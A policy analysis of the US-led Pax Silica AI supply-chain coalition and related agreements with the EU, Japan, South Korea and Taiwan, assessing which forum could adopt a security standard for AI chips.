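Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired the first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists seven countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration that day: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race*.

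Qatar signed Pax Silica on 12 January 2026, and the UAE signed two days later. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) quotes an Emirati minister who expected membership to speed up American approval of his country's investments and to confirm the UAE as a "trusted partner". India also joined, and in April the Philippines became the 13th signatory, according to *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026).

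The largest group joined in June, around the second summit. The European Commission signed for the EU on 23 June, together with Germany and Greece, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington the same week, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2026). Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* adds Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama. That makes ten new signatories, matching the count in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), though an American official spoke of nine. The blog of TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, puts the coalition's total at 24.

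Sjoerdsma said that membership would strengthen the Netherlands' trading position. Five months later he told parliament that the Netherlands would not be dictated to over the MATCH Act. The two positions are compatible because the declaration leaves the Netherlands in full control of its export licensing.

On 15 November 2026, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Outlook India adds the European Commission to that list. There seems to have been no announcement by early December that they had signed. If they have not, the more specific of the two texts still does not cover the countries that supply EUV machines and their optics.

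### What the signatories promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short, and its main verbs are "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "seek". It does not mention location checks, tamper protection, attestation or any other feature of a chip. Under the closest passage, governments should cooperate when they enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies, so each government keeps its own rules. A Dutch official can satisfy this passage by enforcing Dutch licences, even if those licences let ASML service a machine that an American company may not service.

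The declaration also doesn't set conditions for membership, voting rules or a procedure for removing a member. Chip buyers may care most about the passage in which the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but the text doesn't define a trusted partner.

The San Francisco Declaration supplies some of the missing definitions. In January, Helberg had said the participants' role was to hold talks and reach a basic understanding of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to UDN's *美「矽和平」納台灣 次卿：成員可信賴不受他國收買*. Ten months later, the ten signatories agreed on definitions of both. The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full, includes goods, software, components and the means of producing them among sensitive technologies if their theft or "illicit transfer" would give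 hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Smuggled GPUs and lithography machines both fit this definition.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. Five are proposed:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last group would be the obvious one to work on chip security, but the State Department has so far published little about it beyond its name. It could just as easily focus on cyberattacks against data centres. Outlook India, citing the Financial Times, reports that the signatories also agreed to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, including chip design and chipmaking equipment. The declaration itself doesn't include this commitment, so the groups will presumably draw up the list. It would help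 decide which products a standard should cover, but not what the standard should require of them.

Neither declaration names China, but China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". The State Department has described the aim as reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it as leverage, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that BIS released its new data-centre rule on the day of the signing. That rule is binding and Washington issued it alone, whereas its agreement with the nine partners sets out general principles.

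### Projects that touch on hardware

Two American projects come close to addressing hardware security. The first is PaxPass, which Helberg presented at the June summit. It will combine cargo verification, AI-based risk assessment and faster customs clearance for trusted shipments, and the United States has committed $50 million to it, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

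PaxPass could confirm that a crate of GPUs left an approved factory and reached the right port. That would not have stopped the smuggler with the Malaysian shell company, whose chips were diverted after they had cleared customs and reached a data centre in Malaysia. The cargo record could still be useful if the packaging firm attached the chips' public keys to it. The buyer would then have each chip sign a reply when it was installed, and if no chips in a crate replied within a few weeks, that would prompt an inspection. Nobody seems to have proposed this addition, which would be cheap compared with changing the silicon.

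The State Department is also piloting a "concierge" service that helps partner countries buy AI hardware and software. ExecutiveGov reports that the service is meant to promote cryptographic verification and secure supply chain practices. Cryptographic verification could mean attestation by the chips, or only digital signatures on software and shipping documents. Either way, the service has some leverage because it could recommend only products that meet a given specification.

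The coalition's largest project, a proposed 1,620-hectare technology hub in Capas, in the Philippine province of Tarlac, is much less certain. Indigenous groups, farmers' advocates and students oppose it, and on 20 November President Marcos said "there is no deal yet", according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). His science secretary expects the site to produce semiconductors, not host data centres. The head of Taiwan's trade promotion body, TAITRA, thinks the Philippines could become a regional centre for chip packaging. Factories would fit tamper-evident mountings during packaging, and a new plant could plan for them from the start, whereas TSMC would have to rearrange lines that are already full. But the hub has no contract, so it will not package AI chips for years. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds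 "few tangible outcomes to date" from the coalition as a whole.

### Why Taiwan takes part without signing

The State Department left Taiwan off the list of participants it published the day before the first summit, which led to reports that Washington had sidelined it. Helberg denied this, saying Taiwan had attended all the sessions where one would expect it to play an important role, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He also said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic dialogue with Taipei. Asked whether Taiwan could become a full member, he requested room for "sensitive conversations".

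Helberg is probably right about duplication, but that doesn't fully explain Taiwan's absence, since Japan and South Korea also have bilateral talks with Washington and both signed. The larger obstacle is diplomatic, because none of the signatories named above recognises Taiwan as a state, and China objects when governments treat it as one. Some members also have close ties with Beijing. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both Pax Silica and China's rival World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026). The coalition might have lost some of its newer members if Taiwan had signed.

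Taiwan has not signed the declaration, but on 27 January 2026 Taiwanese and American representatives signed a joint statement endorsing its principles. President Lai Ching-te called the statement a sign of shared commitment to economic security, and Focus Taiwan's *Lai* (2026) reports that it includes a plan for further cooperation. By June the State Department was calling Taiwan a "non-signatory participant", and a deputy minister represented Taiwan at the second summit. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, considers this status "part of the design". American officials have hinted that Taiwan could sign later, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

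Taiwan's status complicates binding commitments but does not rule them out. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as an "economy". It makes agreements with the United States through the American Institute in Taiwan, which is nominally private, and Taiwan's representative office in Washington. A chip-security agreement could use similar arrangements if its drafters wrote "participants" instead of "states".

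Giving Taiwan influence over a standard is harder than giving it membership. TSMC would carry out much of any standard, but a participant that hasn't signed may have no formal say in what the standard requires. Taiwan would then be adopting a text that others had negotiated, as it does with the Wassenaar lists. It could refuse to admit inspectors until it has a place in the technical group that drafts the specification. It has enough leverage to get that place, since the other members cannot make nearly as many of the chips elsewhere.

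### The EU's promise of August 2025

The EU–US joint statement of 21 August 2025 was mainly a tariff deal. The United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres, or about a million chips at $40,000 each. It also planned to work with Washington to "adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with those of the United States", to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would try to facilitate chip exports once such requirements were in place.

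Of the texts discussed here, only this one offers chips in exchange for security rules. It resembles the CNAS proposal that Washington exempt chips with defined security features from future restrictions, except that here the buyer's government makes the promise. It also helps that the requirements come before the easier exports.

The statement doesn't define "technology security requirements". They could include export controls, screening of foreign investors or guards at data centres. In August 2025 they could hardly have included location checks, because American law did not require any. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, American requirements will include them, and Washington could argue that the EU has already promised to follow. The Commission could reply that it had agreed to work towards the rules of 2025. The statement allows both readings and has no procedure for choosing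 between them. Because it only states intentions, neither side could take the other to court over it.

The Commission would also need the support of EU member states, which adopt new export controls individually. It has more influence over funding. The EU plans to support a small number of "AI gigafactories", each with roughly 100,000 advanced chips, and could make an agreed security standard a condition of that support.

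The two sides do not appear to have published any common requirements since then. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a step towards secure supply chains but does not mention the promise of the previous August.

### Memoranda with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

In late October 2025 the United States signed non-binding memoranda with Japan and South Korea, called "Technology Prosperity Deals", that cover AI, quantum computing and several other fields. In the AI sections, the governments broadly agree to promote exports of each other's AI hardware and software and to enforce protections on sensitive technology. They also want their AI institutes to work together on measurement and standards. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the agency that CNAS wanted to draft a chip-security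 specification. The memoranda therefore connect the offices suited to this work, although neither seems to mention security features in chips.

Japan and the United States also issued a joint statement just before the first Pax Silica summit. Taiwan's main deal is about trade. In January 2026, its companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Washington agreed to set a 15% tariff on Taiwanese goods and to give companies that build factories in America some relief from future chip tariffs.

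| Partner | Text | What it offers a chip-security agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Joint statement, August 2025 | Easier chip exports in return for security requirements |
| Japan | Technology memorandum, October 2025; joint statement, December 2025 | Cooperation between AI institutes on standards |
| South Korea | Technology memorandum, October 2025 | The same, with the country that makes most of the memory |
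| Taiwan | Trade and investment memorandum, and joint statement on Pax Silica, both January 2026 | A channel that does not require diplomatic recognition |

Governments can sign memoranda quickly and drop them just as easily. In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a similar technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade disputes, within days of Britain signing the Pax Silica Declaration. In January 2026 President Trump threatened higher tariffs on South Korea because its parliament had not yet approved an investment deal. The same month he threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, that opposed his plans for Greenland. He withdrew that threat within days, but by then the European Parliament had suspended work on the EU's side of the August bargain.

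These quarrels show how quickly a dispute unrelated to chips can interrupt technical cooperation. That matters to an official in Seoul or The Hague who has to recommend a security feature that will last for the ten-year life of a data centre.

### The draft rule of March 2026

Early in March 2026, journalists obtained a US draft on AI chip exports that would have involved foreign governments much more directly. According to press reports, the requirements depended on the size of the purchase. Purchases of fewer than about 1,000 chips could have gone through a simpler procedure if the exporter monitored the chips. Larger purchases would have required assurances from the buyer's government, and American officials could have visited the sites. For installations of 200,000 chips or more, the US was considering whether to also ask the foreign government for investment in American data centres.

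A European company that bought 200,000 of the million chips in the August statement would have reached the top level. Its government would then have had to vouch for a private data centre, much as importing governments once certified safeguard plans for supercomputers. Relying on the government has advantages over relying on the exporter, because a government can search a building and prosecute a false declaration, and it has more to lose than a shell company does.

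The demand for investment weakened the draft as a security measure. Building a data centre in Texas does not stop chips from leaving one in Europe, and allies could reasonably have suspected that Washington was using security to extract money. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from review by other departments in mid-March, before publishing it. The rule that BIS issued in November relies on suppliers and their customers' records rather than on assurances from foreign governments.

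### Where a standard could start

A loose coalition can move quickly. The UAE attended the first summit without signing and joined a month later, and no parliament had to ratify anything. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) that representatives of 35 countries and regions attended the June summit. Members can also start projects in small groups, as the United States and the Philippines are trying to do.

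Pax Silica is easy to join, but membership means very little in law. Singapore is a founding member, yet BIS lists it among the five countries where diversion is most likely. Israel is also a founder, but its chip designers still cannot qualify for the provisional status that Taiwanese ones can get. Companies in both countries might question the value of being a trusted partner. The coalition's size is also a problem. A register of chip locations would be sensitive even if only the six main suppliers shared it, and few of them would want to open it to a member that also belongs to China's organisation.

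Some countries may also resist compulsory features. At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that, according to MLex's summary, commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A standard that gave its users faster export licences would fit that declaration better than a requirement that offered no benefit.

| Possible venue | Strength | Main weakness |
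|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica working group | All six suppliers take part in the coalition, Taiwan included | Cannot bind anyone |
| EU–US joint statement | Already links security rules to chip supply | Leaves out the countries that make the chips |
| Bilateral memoranda | Connect standards institutes | Washington can suspend them over other disputes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Established control lists | Russia can block changes; Taiwan is not a member |
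| Common Criteria arrangement | Laboratories and certificates already exist | Low recognition outside Europe; Taiwan is not a member |

Governments could probably adopt a chip-security standard most easily through the proposed Pax Silica group on AI security and resilience. It is the only one of these venues that could include both Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, provided the Netherlands signs the San Francisco Declaration or the group admits non-signatories. The group's remit is still open, so members could add chip security without having to amend it. The group would do best to let the six main supplier countries draft the text and then invite the other members to adopt it.

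The specification would have to get its legal force from elsewhere. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could write it into their own export or procurement rules, and Taiwan could accept it through its channel with Washington. The EU could use it to make the August 2025 promise specific. For the United States, the Chip Security Act would be the obvious choice if it passes, because Commerce could accept checks by organisations that an ally had approved. Commerce would have to propose its rule by about late September 2027. To influence the rule, the working group would need a draft specification by that summer, but as of early December it had not announced a first meeting.
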